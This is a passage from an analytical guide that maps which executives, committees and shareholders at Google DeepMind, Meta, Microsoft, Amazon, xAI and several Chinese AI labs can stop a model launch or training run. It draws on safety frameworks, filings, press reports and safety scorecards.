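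In the first case, 18 of the 94 people who say nothing are concerned, or 19%, almost the same share as among all leavers. In the second, 10 of the 86 silent people are concerned, or 12%. Silence is therefore slight evidence that people are content when they are free to speak, and almost no evidence when they aren't. Most of the silent people in both cases have no serious concerns, so silence isn't evidence of a hidden scandal either.

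### Adjusting the map

Before using a former employee's account, an analyst should check which agreements bound the speaker when they made the statement. A former OpenAI employee who praised the company's safety process in early 2024 was probably under a lifelong ban on criticizing it, so the praise is almost no evidence about the process. The same praise in 2026 deserves a little more weight if the speaker has confirmed being released from the ban and no longer owns shares. Criticism from someone who gave up money to make it is stronger evidence that the speaker is sincere, but not that they knew who made a decision.

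An accusation without names, dates or documents may come from someone who knows little, or from someone who knows a lot but is bound by a confidentiality agreement. Asking the speaker which agreements still apply can help the analyst tell which, although some agreements forbid an answer. The analyst shouldn't press a source to break a contract to fill a gap in the evidence.

For a disputed launch, it also helps to list everyone whose role would have given them direct knowledge of it, such as the chair of the review group, whoever wrote the test report and the directors on the safety committee. The analyst then notes who has spoken publicly and, for those who haven't, whether they are known to be free to speak, known to be bound by an agreement, or neither. If the only public accounts come from two people who weren't present when the decision was made, the entry should stay at low confidence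 even if both are honest and agree.

Statements made under legal compulsion largely avoid this problem, because a private contract generally can't excuse a witness from answering a court's questions. Sutskever, for example, gave his deposition although he reportedly remained under a mutual agreement. Witnesses under compulsion also risk more by lying, and because a lawyer picks them, people who are content or frightened have to answer as well as critics. But the lawyer usually has little reason to call the engineer who was on duty when a training run stopped.

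## Mapping developers inside larger corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides build and sell AI models, so each company's charter and safety framework cover the same business. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX also build large models alongside much bigger businesses. At these companies, the people with the most say over a launch may work outside the lab.

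The parent company sets the lab's budget, schedules the products that will use the model and allocates computing hardware. An executive who moves chips from the lab to the cloud business can end a training run without considering whether the model is dangerous. Securities filings help less than they do with Anthropic, because the head of a division usually isn't among the officers whose departure the parent must report. The lab and the corporation also have separate review councils with similar names.

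### Three extra steps

1. Find the legal entity that publishes the framework. A regulator would hold that entity to the text, and it may not be the lab whose brand is on the model.
2. Find the executive who owns the product in which the model will launch. This person usually has a launch date to meet and may outrank the lab's safety staff.
3. Find the last point at which the head of the lab can refuse. Once product teams have the model, stopping it may take an order from the parent's chief executive.

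### Google DeepMind's framework and forums

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest version on the company's list in July. It sets two kinds of danger threshold, Critical Capability Levels for risks of severe harm and the new Tracked Capability Levels for risks of significant but lesser harm. A model that reaches either kind can launch externally "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Under the coding used for the verbs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, this counts as a veto, but its holder is unknown.

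The same function can also waive the full capability assessment for small, private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, so it helps decide which launches get one.

The framework sets no comparable gate for training. A model that has crossed a misuse threshold can continue in development if its weights are secure enough, and an unspecified "we" may judge the existing security adequate. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external launches. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, the gate also covers high-risk internal use, but not further training. The framework therefore doesn't identify a person, office or committee that can halt a run.

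Google used to be more specific. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) listed three bodies that might approve the response when a model neared a threshold: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so a reader couldn't tell which one decided. The launch rule in version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) referred only to the "governance function", without naming any body.

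Version 3.1 added a governance section of only three sentences. A member of GovAI's team complained in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that Google doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The post also points out that the text now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". This suggests that the parent has taken over the commitments, which matters for the first of the extra steps.

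The best evidence on who approves a launch at Google is its *Progress Report* (February 2026), which identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that "approves model releases". Separate reviews cover the applications that Google then builds on each model. Those reviews take place partly in the wider company, so the model review is probably the lab's last formal chance to refuse. Google doesn't disclose who sits on the forum, how it votes or whether anyone can overrule it.

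The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members. The council gives "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, so its role is advisory. The presence of directors on it does not show that Alphabet's board approves launches.

### The people above and around the forum

On 5 August 2026 Google replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind with his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis became chair, and in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* he said he would work on strategy with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and advise Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the "final say on major decisions" for the lab, according to Cai's *Inside the Google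 executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (2026). Launching a flagship model is surely a major decision, but the spokesperson didn't explain how Kavukcuoglu's final say fits with the forum's approval.

Effective authority also shifted before the title changed. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had handed day-to-day management of Gemini, Google's main model family, to deputies soon after starting it in 2023. A map based on the organisation chart would put Hassabis in charge of Gemini until August 2026, which is probably wrong.

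Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, is also Google's chief AI architect, responsible for building Gemini into the company's products. Cai recalls an earlier Reuters report that Hassabis, when he led the lab, had worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin holds no executive title, but Cai reports that he has pushed resources towards areas such as self-improving AI. Cai attributes this to one anonymous source, and Google declined to answer questions about Brin's involvement. The claim that Brin urged staff to concentrate on Gemini is better supported, because two people described his remarks.

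Brin's formal influence comes from his Alphabet shares. Class B shares carry ten votes each, Class A shares carry one and Class C shares carry none. Through their Class B shares, Brin and co-founder Larry Page have long held just over half of the votes together. This lets them elect the directors, who can replace Pichai, who can replace Kavukcuoglu. Neither founder has a majority alone, so an analyst should check both holdings in the latest proxy statement (the document a company sends to shareholders before a vote).

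| Actor | Power | Decision | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate governance function" | Veto | Launch of a model past a threshold | Google's framework, April 2026 | High for the rule, unknown for the holder |
| Launch Review forum | Decide | Model releases | Google's progress report, February 2026 | High for February, medium since the August reorganisation |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Decide | "Major decisions" for the lab | Google's statement to Reuters, August 2026 | High for the role, medium that it covers a disputed launch |
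| Sundar Pichai | Appoint or remove | Head of the lab | Reporting line, August 2026 | Medium, inferred |
| AGI Futures Council | Recommend | Long-term strategy | Google's progress report, February 2026 | High |
| Page and Brin together | Appoint or remove | Alphabet's directors | Alphabet's share structure | High |
| Sergey Brin | Informal influence | Resources for training | One anonymous source, August 2026 | Low |
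| Nobody identified | Halt | Training runs | No public rule found | Unknown |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free without publishing anything about its safety tests, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card (Google's name for a short system card) because the company considered the release "experimental".

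Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had not answered questions about whether the UK and US government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that AI companies had promised the Biden administration safety reports in 2023 and again in 2024. Google had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which include a pledge of public transparency. The model card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, by Kahn and Nolan, quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

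PauseAI campaigns to stop frontier development, so its description of the episode as a violation is a judgement by an interested party. Its dates are easy to check and match Fortune's. They show that Google launched the product before publishing the safety report, but not that it skipped testing, since a spokesperson said it had tested the model internally before release. A safety team might have approved the launch on time and written it up late, or might have had no power to stop it, and outsiders couldn't tell which. The date when somebody accepted the risk would help distinguish the two, but Google hasn't published it.

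The word "experimental" is the more useful clue. If that label exempted a launch from the usual report, whoever applied it had a power that no framework listed. A product executive gave the explanation, which is slight evidence that the product side controlled the label, though companies often let product people answer such questions.

Google did better with its next generation of models, publishing Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November to accompany the launch. Version 3.1 of the framework also leaves less room for the 2025 explanation, because its waiver for low-risk launches covers small private releases, not free models open to everyone. But the waiver concerns the assessment, and Google doesn't promise in the framework to publish a report at launch. That duty now comes mainly from California's law.

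In September 2026 Google limited the launch of Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would withhold the model from the public for the time being. Two weeks later, Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. So somebody at Google can restrict a flagship model for safety reasons, but AFP attributes the decision only to "Google", and it is still unclear who holds that power.

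### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the main decision-making powers to the company's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who together assign each model a risk level. The rule on launches is less clear. One passage says the Chief AI Officer "or" the director may approve a model, while another makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval. The safer reading is that the Chief AI Officer must approve and the director may ask for more tests or safeguards.

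The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director and must ensure the director has enough staff, money and computing power. A director who wanted to block a launch would therefore be opposing the person who controls the budget for safety testing. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) identified Alexandr Wang as Chief AI Officer and described Meta as speeding up its AI work under him. The executive who has to approve the risk is also the one under pressure to ship. The EU's code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, recommends separating those roles.

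Meta has softened its wording on training. In its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and nobody could mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Meta removed that explicit promise from the matching sentence in version 2, though a table there still allows development of a critical model to proceed only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. Meta doesn't say who would give the order to stop.

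Meta has other bodies that could act as checks: a company-wide risk review for launches, an internal governance function that reviews risk management, and a board that oversees compliance. Staff reports of breaches go to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, though either of the last two could be the subject of the complaint. California's law would keep an accused officer out of the quarterly briefing on such reports, but it is unclear how Meta handles the initial report in that case.

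Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chair, has no stated role in the framework. But he holds around 60% of the shareholder votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Unlike either of Alphabet's founders, he can on his own choose the directors whose job is to supervise him. If he and Wang disagreed about a launch, Zuckerberg would almost certainly win, whatever the framework provides.

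### Microsoft and Amazon

In its comparison, METR counted twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, including Microsoft and Amazon. Both companies published their first versions in February 2025, so an analyst should look for later ones before using the entries here.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns the final decision on deploying a risky model to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, "or their delegates". They receive the test results and a recommendation. The framework gives the officers' titles but not their names. Microsoft also committed to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it couldn't sufficiently mitigate, but didn't say who would order the pause. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, have jointly led the company's Responsible AI Council, so they are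 the most likely to hold this authority, though confidence in that is low.

Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, a team that finds a model has passed a critical threshold reports it to the senior vice-president in charge of model development, the Chief Security Officer and the company's lawyers. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and makes a go/no-go decision. The framework is more specific about who receives the report than about who decides. Reporting to security and legal, which are outside the model team, is an advantage over Meta's arrangement, but neither has a stated veto.

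Neither parent has founders' shares with extra votes, so their boards are harder for one person to control. The map must also separate the models these companies build from those they host for others. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the test, but this is evidence about OpenAI's model and an older arrangement.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 predates its parent. The company wrote then that it intended to designate "risk owners" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, which is a plan and not an appointment. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. An analyst should first look for a newer framework under either company's name, since California's law requires one from a developer of this size.

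Elon Musk founded xAI and runs SpaceX. According to filings with the US communications regulator, he held a large majority of SpaceX's votes years before the two companies merged. Researchers can check SpaceX's share filings for his current percentage, who can remove him as chief executive, and whether any board committee has a duty that covers AI models. If none does, Musk would be the only person identifiable from the filings as able to halt a training run or block a launch. A named risk owner would also belong on the map, but showing that they had a veto would require separate evidence that Musk could not overrule them.

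| Developer | Best supported chain for a launch | Weakest link | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum, then Kavukcuoglu, then Pichai | Whether Kavukcuoglu can overrule the forum | Medium |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk, then Chief AI Officer, then Zuckerberg | The director's independence from the Chief AI Officer | High for the Chief AI Officer's approval, medium for the rest |
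| Microsoft | Recommendation, then executive officers or delegates | Who the officers and delegates are | Medium for February 2025, low for today |
| Amazon | Model team's report, then senior leadership | Who counts as "senior leadership" | Medium for February 2025, low for today |
| xAI | Musk | Whether anyone below Musk can refuse | High for Musk, unknown for everyone else |

None of the five has a well-documented chain for halting a training run.

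### Whether a large parent adds checks or removes them

One view is that a big corporation brings lawyers, auditors and a board that answers to public shareholders. The opposing view is that the lab's safety staff must compete for influence there with cloud sales, advertising and the product calendar.

The documents mostly support the optimistic view. Google has legal, compliance and safety reviews and checks applications again after approving the model. Amazon sends alarming results to its security chief and lawyers, and the people who decide at Microsoft are probably outside the team that builds the models. But these are the companies' own descriptions of their rules. There is no public case of a parent's legal or audit staff stopping a frontier model that its lab wanted to launch. Public-company duties also put little pressure on such decisions. Alphabet took in more than $400 billion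 in 2025, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals less than a minute and a half of its revenue.

More events support the pessimistic view, though none is decisive. In April 2024 Google moved its research division's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* said they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people the other way, into the global affairs organisation. Staff worried that the team would lose independence and the ability to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* credits the *Wall Street Journal* for the same facts, so the two accounts probably count as one source.

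Moving the team to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy, may make it harder for the team to see a model early or to report something embarrassing. Google could reasonably answer that a reviewer who doesn't report to the head of the lab is more independent of the lab, which is the reasoning behind the EU code's separate roles. Whether the move removed a check depends on whether the team ever had a say in launches, which isn't publicly known.

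Employees also have less leverage at a larger company. OpenAI's employees forced their board to retreat in 2023 because the company would have been almost empty without them. Axios reports that several Google employees publicly said they had resigned over an April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon use the company's technology. Alphabet can replace a few people, and it would still have its search and advertising businesses even if it lost a whole lab.

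The evidence leans slightly towards the pessimistic view for catastrophic risks. Corporate reviewers have long experience with privacy, copyright and consumer law, and they probably do stop or change launches on those grounds. The risk that a model might help somebody build a weapon or escape its developer's control is newer to them, and the people who understand it best work in the lab. A single documented refusal could reverse this judgement, for example if a court exhibit showed that Alphabet's lawyers had held back a Gemini model over its cyber capabilities. Until then, an analyst should record that a parent company's audit and legal functions receive information, and mark their power to stop a launch as "unknown".

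## Mapping Chinese developers

The corporate groups covered so far publish safety frameworks, though some are vague about who decides. None of the twelve developers that METR counted as having such a policy is Chinese. Former employees of Chinese labs seldom speak publicly about disputed launches, and no court case has produced testimony like that in *Musk v. Altman*. An analyst can find good evidence on who owns and manages each company and some on what the state requires, but very little on how any particular decision was made.

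| Source | What it can establish | Main trap |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration records | Shareholders, capital and the dates of changes | They leave out private agreements between shareholders |
| Hong Kong prospectuses and annual reports | Votes, directors, officers' duties, important suppliers | Drafts have blanks, and some documents disappear |
| The internet regulator's lists of registered AI services | Which services are registered, and when | They cover only services for the mainland public |
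| Technical reports | Tests and training methods | Researchers write them and rarely mention launch decisions |
| Chinese business press | Reorganisations, letters to staff, changes of boss | Many articles can share one origin |

Technical reports can also help date a departure. DeepSeek has used asterisks in its author lists to mark contributors who had left the company, so an analyst can recognize an outdated profile.

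Prospectus documents are worth saving as soon as they appear, because some stay online only briefly. When MiniMax prepared to list, it posted its Chinese lawyers' legal opinions for only 14 days. Its articles of association are easier to find, because the company keeps the current version on its own website and the stock exchange's.

### What the state decides

Since August 2023, companies offering the mainland public generative AI services that could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It can stop a public launch by refusing registration, so a map should mark this veto as high confidence.

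But registration doesn't apply to training, to models that only a company's own staff use, or to services that only foreigners can use. MiniMax, for example, earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China. The assessment also focuses on illegal and politically sensitive output, so a pass is weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone attack a power grid.

China's ethics review rules, in force since December 2023, require organisations that do AI research in ethically sensitive areas to set up a review committee. Anyone developing a model that can mobilise public opinion also needs a second review by outside experts. On paper, the rules give a committee a say before development starts, which OpenAI's and Google's frameworks don't.

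The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to support the organisation's activities. In state-owned enterprises, these organisations discuss and decide major issues. In private companies, their stated role is to guide the business to follow the law and Party policy, and they have no general right to decide on products. An analyst should record a private lab's Party branch as "receive information" and its effective authority as unknown. The analyst should also check whether the branch secretary is an executive, who might have power over launches through that job.

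China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training, which registration doesn't. They would help an analyst most if they required each company to name whoever approves a training run. The announcement alone doesn't change any entry.

### DeepSeek

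Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for the lab's early work. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, so until then no outside investor could threaten to withdraw funding. Liang put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised in that first round, according to a source cited by Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Before the round, there was speculation that a state chip fund would lead it instead.

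The second round shows how to read registration records. In November, 31 outside investors joined a partnership that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek's operating company. *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the managing partner is a company that contributed 0.0001% of the partnership's capital. Liang owns 99% of the managing partner, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The investors share in the profits, and Liang controls the partnership. Both outlets relied on the same registration filing, so they count as one source.

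IT之家 puts Liang's direct and indirect stake at about 67.42%. Changing a Chinese company's articles normally takes two-thirds of the votes, so a 67.42% vote would be just enough. The figure probably covers only Liang's economic interest. If so, he would control about 85% of the votes, because he can also direct the partnership's votes. However, shareholders can privately agree to different rules, which the registry wouldn't show.

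The delay of R2, the planned successor to DeepSeek's R1 model, is the best test of whether this ownership gives Liang control over launches. The Information reported in June 2025 that he was dissatisfied with R2 and that engineers were working to improve it until he approved its release. In August the Financial Times attributed the delay to failed attempts to train on Huawei chips, which the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use. Both accounts relied on anonymous sources, and both could be right. Together they suggest that Liang decides when a model is ready, while the state can influence which chips DeepSeek trains it on.

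Liang also paused the second funding round. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, relays a Bloomberg report that in July he verbally told investors to hold off, after his remarks about Nvidia chips and China's lag behind the United States spread online. This shows he could halt a deal worth billions of dollars without a written order, but it isn't evidence that he could stop a model's training or launch.

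The leaked remarks came from a nearly four-hour meeting with investors in May. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was authentic (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). But in June, before the leak, Jiang reported that a source had described Liang making similar points about pursuing general intelligence at an investor meeting in May. Liang's annoyance would also be odd if somebody had invented the transcript. The gist is probably genuine, though the exact wording is less certain because more than one transcript circulated. Liang's support for open-source models in the transcript is evidence of his preferences, not of how DeepSeek approves a launch.

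### Zhipu

Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, also calls itself Z.AI, and its legal name in English is Knowledge Atlas Technology. An analyst who searches for only one of these names will miss documents.

Its investors include state-owned funds, according to Webull's summary of its fundraising. But the founders and their holding companies agreed to vote together, and they held about 33% of the shares before the January 2026 listing. That was slightly less than the third that guarantees a block on changes to the articles of association, but enough to block them if a few other shareholders didn't vote. New share issues have probably reduced the percentage since.

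Zhipu has disclosed more about internal review than DeepSeek has. Its Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee must approve models before development and again before a service launches, which gives it a formal veto at both points, as the 2023 ethics rules require. Zhipu doesn't explain who could overrule the committee, and there is no public record of the committee refusing a model. Zhipu also says that during training it gives more weight to mainstream media and aligns its labelling rules with "core socialist values", so the committee may spend more time on content than on dangerous capabilities.

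The release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 doesn't show who at Knowledge Atlas Technology could have stopped it. In the company's *Launch of GLM-5.2*, the board is "pleased to announce" the model. But companies listed in Hong Kong routinely announce news in their board's name, so the phrase would appear whether the directors had voted on the launch or learned of it afterwards.

### MiniMax

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Zhipu. Its founder, Yan Junjie, is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes "making major business decisions" among the duties of both Yan and the president, Yun Yeyi, so the wording doesn't show which of them would win a disagreement about a launch.

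Voting rights show how much of MiniMax's board Yan can choose. Lei Diwang's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026) reports that Yan's main holding company owns 19.96% of the shares, each carrying ten votes. Based on the share counts in the annual report, that gives him about 60% of the votes on ordinary matters. MiniMax's prospectus lists a few more ten-vote shares held by Yan's other companies, and if he still has them, his total is about 71%. Under Hong Kong's listing rules, each share carries only one vote on some matters, including the appointment of independent directors, which reduces Yan's share of the votes to about a quarter. He can therefore choose six of the nine directors with his own votes, but he needs other shareholders' support to appoint the three independent directors.

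One of the nine is an Alibaba executive. Alibaba is also a large shareholder, one of MiniMax's five biggest suppliers and a competitor with its own models. MiniMax attributes the rise in its research spending mainly to cloud services for training, so a supplier that withdrew them could slow a run. There is no sign that Alibaba has threatened this, so the map should list the power as plausible but unused.

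Before MiniMax releases a product or update, it checks for legal risks and obtains any licences it needs. It describes these checks alongside the legal department's work, so the legal department can probably delay a launch. MiniMax also promises reviews at every stage from a project's start to its withdrawal, but it doesn't identify who can refuse approval.

MiniMax released its M2.5 model in February 2026, a month after listing its shares. The release is almost no evidence of who could have stopped it, because nobody is known to have objected. A postponed release would be more useful. The company is preparing to list in mainland China as well, which would require another prospectus that might fill some of these gaps.

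### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba's Qwen models come from Tongyi Laboratory, which has been part of its cloud business. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, so its filings are a good source on the group's directors, but not on how the lab approves a model. A partnership of senior managers can nominate a simple majority of the board, which makes it hard for outside shareholders to replace the chief executive, Eddie Wu.

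Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, resigned in March 2026. According to Chinese press reports of a letter to staff, Wu accepted the resignation, kept Zhou Jingren in charge of the laboratory and set up a group, including himself, to coordinate resources for foundation models. This is good evidence that Wu could choose the lab's leaders and influence its computing budget that month, but weaker evidence that he personally approves each Qwen release.

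ByteDance, which owns TikTok, hasn't sold shares to the public, so it has no prospectus. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-backed investor had taken 1% of an important domestic subsidiary and could appoint one of its three directors. The other two can outvote that director, and the subsidiary isn't the parent company that controls the group.

In March 2026 The Information reported that ByteDance had paused the global launch of Seedance 2.0, a video model, after film studios complained about copyright. So someone at ByteDance can hold back a launch for legal reasons. The pause doesn't show who gave the order, or whether they could also hold back a launch over a dangerous capability.

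| Actor | Power | Decision | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet regulator | Veto | Public launch in mainland China | Rules in force since 2023 | High |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Decide | Launch | Reports on R2, 2025; share records, 2026 | High that he can, medium that he delayed R2 |
| Ethics committee, Zhipu | Veto | Development and launch | Company disclosure, 2026 | Medium for the rule, unknown for its use |
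| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Decide | Launch | Offices and votes, 2026 | Medium, inferred |
| Legal department, MiniMax | Veto (delay) | Launch | Annual report, 2026 | Low |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Appoint or remove | Qwen's leaders | Letter to staff, March 2026 | High for that month |
| Nobody identified, ByteDance | Veto | Launch abroad | Seedance pause, March 2026 | High that it happened, unknown for the holder |
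| Nobody identified, all five | Halt | Training run under way | No public rule found | Unknown |

### Safety commitments without a decider

Chinese developers have made safety promises, but mostly as a group. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test for risks and improve disclosure. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish a safety framework and assign roles and responsibilities for carrying it out. Neither set of commitments names the person who can stop a launch at any company.

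In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and calls for suspending development or deployment of models in the red zone. This is the closest Chinese equivalent to the halt rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. But it is a template for developers to adopt, and each developer decides who declares a model red. An analyst should check whether a company has adopted the framework before treating it as that company's rule.

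Concordia AI's surveys of AI safety in China are a good source on which developers have published safety tests or signed commitments. They are much less useful for finding out who can stop a training run or a launch, because the developers haven't disclosed this.

### Three common mistakes

Some analysts overstate the state's role in decisions at Chinese companies. DeepSeek's shareholders now include an investment arm of China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, but its indirect stake is only about 1.3% (7.65% of a partnership that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek), and Liang runs the partnership. The fundraising pause was reportedly due to Liang's anger at the leak. Official pressure could have played a part, since his remarks about American chips were politically awkward, but an entry for it needs a source who describes an instruction. Looking only at shareholdings can also understate the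 state's role, since the authorities could influence DeepSeek's choice of chips without owning any shares.

A developer that hasn't published a framework may still have a process. Zhipu has written procedures for updating and retiring models, although the details an outsider would want aren't public. DeepSeek may have something similar or may rely entirely on Liang's judgement. The right entry for DeepSeek's internal review is "unknown", since the rules for Zhipu aren't evidence of how DeepSeek works.

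Translated summaries cause subtler errors. An unofficial English translation of the Zhipu AI prospectus gives revenue and research spending at about a tenth of the figures in the stock exchange's English version. Chinese counts large sums in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so zeros are easy to lose. The figures in the DeepSeek filing are also easy to misread. The partnership's own capital is 343,897.9 units of ten thousand yuan, about a thousand times its subscription to DeepSeek's capital, which is 343.8974 of the same units. Neither figure is the price of the shares, which press reports put at more than 100 billion yuan.

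A mistranslated term can misstate who holds a power, and the error is easy to miss. The Chinese term for registering an AI service, *bei'an*, literally means putting something on record, and in law it differs from a permit. English writers translate it as "filing", "registration" or "approval". This may be why Zhipu could tell prospective investors that its products had needed no regulatory approval, while MiniMax describes getting "licenses or approvals" before a release. An analyst who read only Zhipu's statement could conclude that the regulator has no veto. The entry should therefore quote the Chinese term and explain what happens to a company that launches without it.

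## Checking the map against published scorecards and trackers

Several organisations grade or compare AI developers' safety practices. Checking a finished map against their work can reveal a document the analyst missed or an entry that is out of date. It is much less useful for confirming that anybody holds a veto, because the graders mostly read the same frameworks and policies as the analyst.

Four of these efforts are recent enough to use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on topics ranging from benchmark results to whistleblowing. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains SaferAI's method and scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much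 companies disclose about their flagship models. METR compares twelve published safety policies without grading them.

| Maker | Governance questions | Coding rule | Evidence accepted | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Company structure and whistleblowing; separately, who decides, advises, audits and oversees | Letter grades from A+ to F | Public documents, press reports and replies to its own survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Seven outside experts, whose grades the institute averages |
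| SaferAI | Who owns risks, decides, challenges, audits and oversees | 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria | Safety frameworks only | Its own researchers, who review one another's scores |
| Transparency Index | Mainly disclosure, not decision rights | 100 indicators | Reports that seven companies submitted, and six that the researchers wrote | University researchers |
| METR | Conditions for halting, and accountability | Lists the policies in which each element is "present" | Published policies only | METR |

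Three of the four indicators behind the institute's governance grade are about whistleblowing, and the fourth is about ownership and legal structure. Questions about who decides on a launch count towards the safety frameworks grade instead, but so do questions about how a company identifies and reduces risks, so neither grade measures who can stop a model.

| Developer | Institute: governance (July 2026) | Institute: safety frameworks (July 2026) | SaferAI: risk governance (December 2025) |
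|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 11% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 15% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | Not covered |
| Zhipu | F | D- | Not covered |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not covered |
| Mistral | F | F | Not covered |
| Microsoft | Not covered | Not covered | 24% |
| Amazon | Not covered | Not covered | 22% |

Small differences in these scores mean very little, because the sources report some scores inconsistently. Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 35% and xAI 16% for governance in their tables, but 39% and 19% in their discussion. The institute gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in a table and C+ in the text below it.

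The scorecards also overlap. For its safety frameworks grade, the institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own panel does the scoring. If both find that a company has no audit function, they have probably relied on the same document, which doesn't mention one. News stories add no further evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for example, reports the institute's results.

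According to the institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, so an analyst should check those before using the figures from December. The newest editions of the Transparency Index and METR's comparison date from December 2025. When the institute checked, two projects by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and AISafetyClaims.org, had not been updated since September 2025, so they are best treated as archives.

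### Anthropic on three scorecards

Anthropic leads the governance columns of both the institute and SaferAI, with a B from the institute and 49% from SaferAI. Much of the apparent gap between those scores comes from the scales. SaferAI's criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and no company reaches 50%. The institute's guide for its safety frameworks grade describes a B as a robust framework with minor gaps. The individual items are more informative than either score.

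| Question | SaferAI, policy of May 2025 | Institute, policy of April 2026 | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear procedure for launch decisions? | 75% | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | They agree |
| Is there an executive risk officer? | 75% | Yes, the same officer | They agree |
| Does a body outside the board oversee decisions? | 75%: the trust hears before a launch | The trust hears after the two officials approve a Risk Report | Date |
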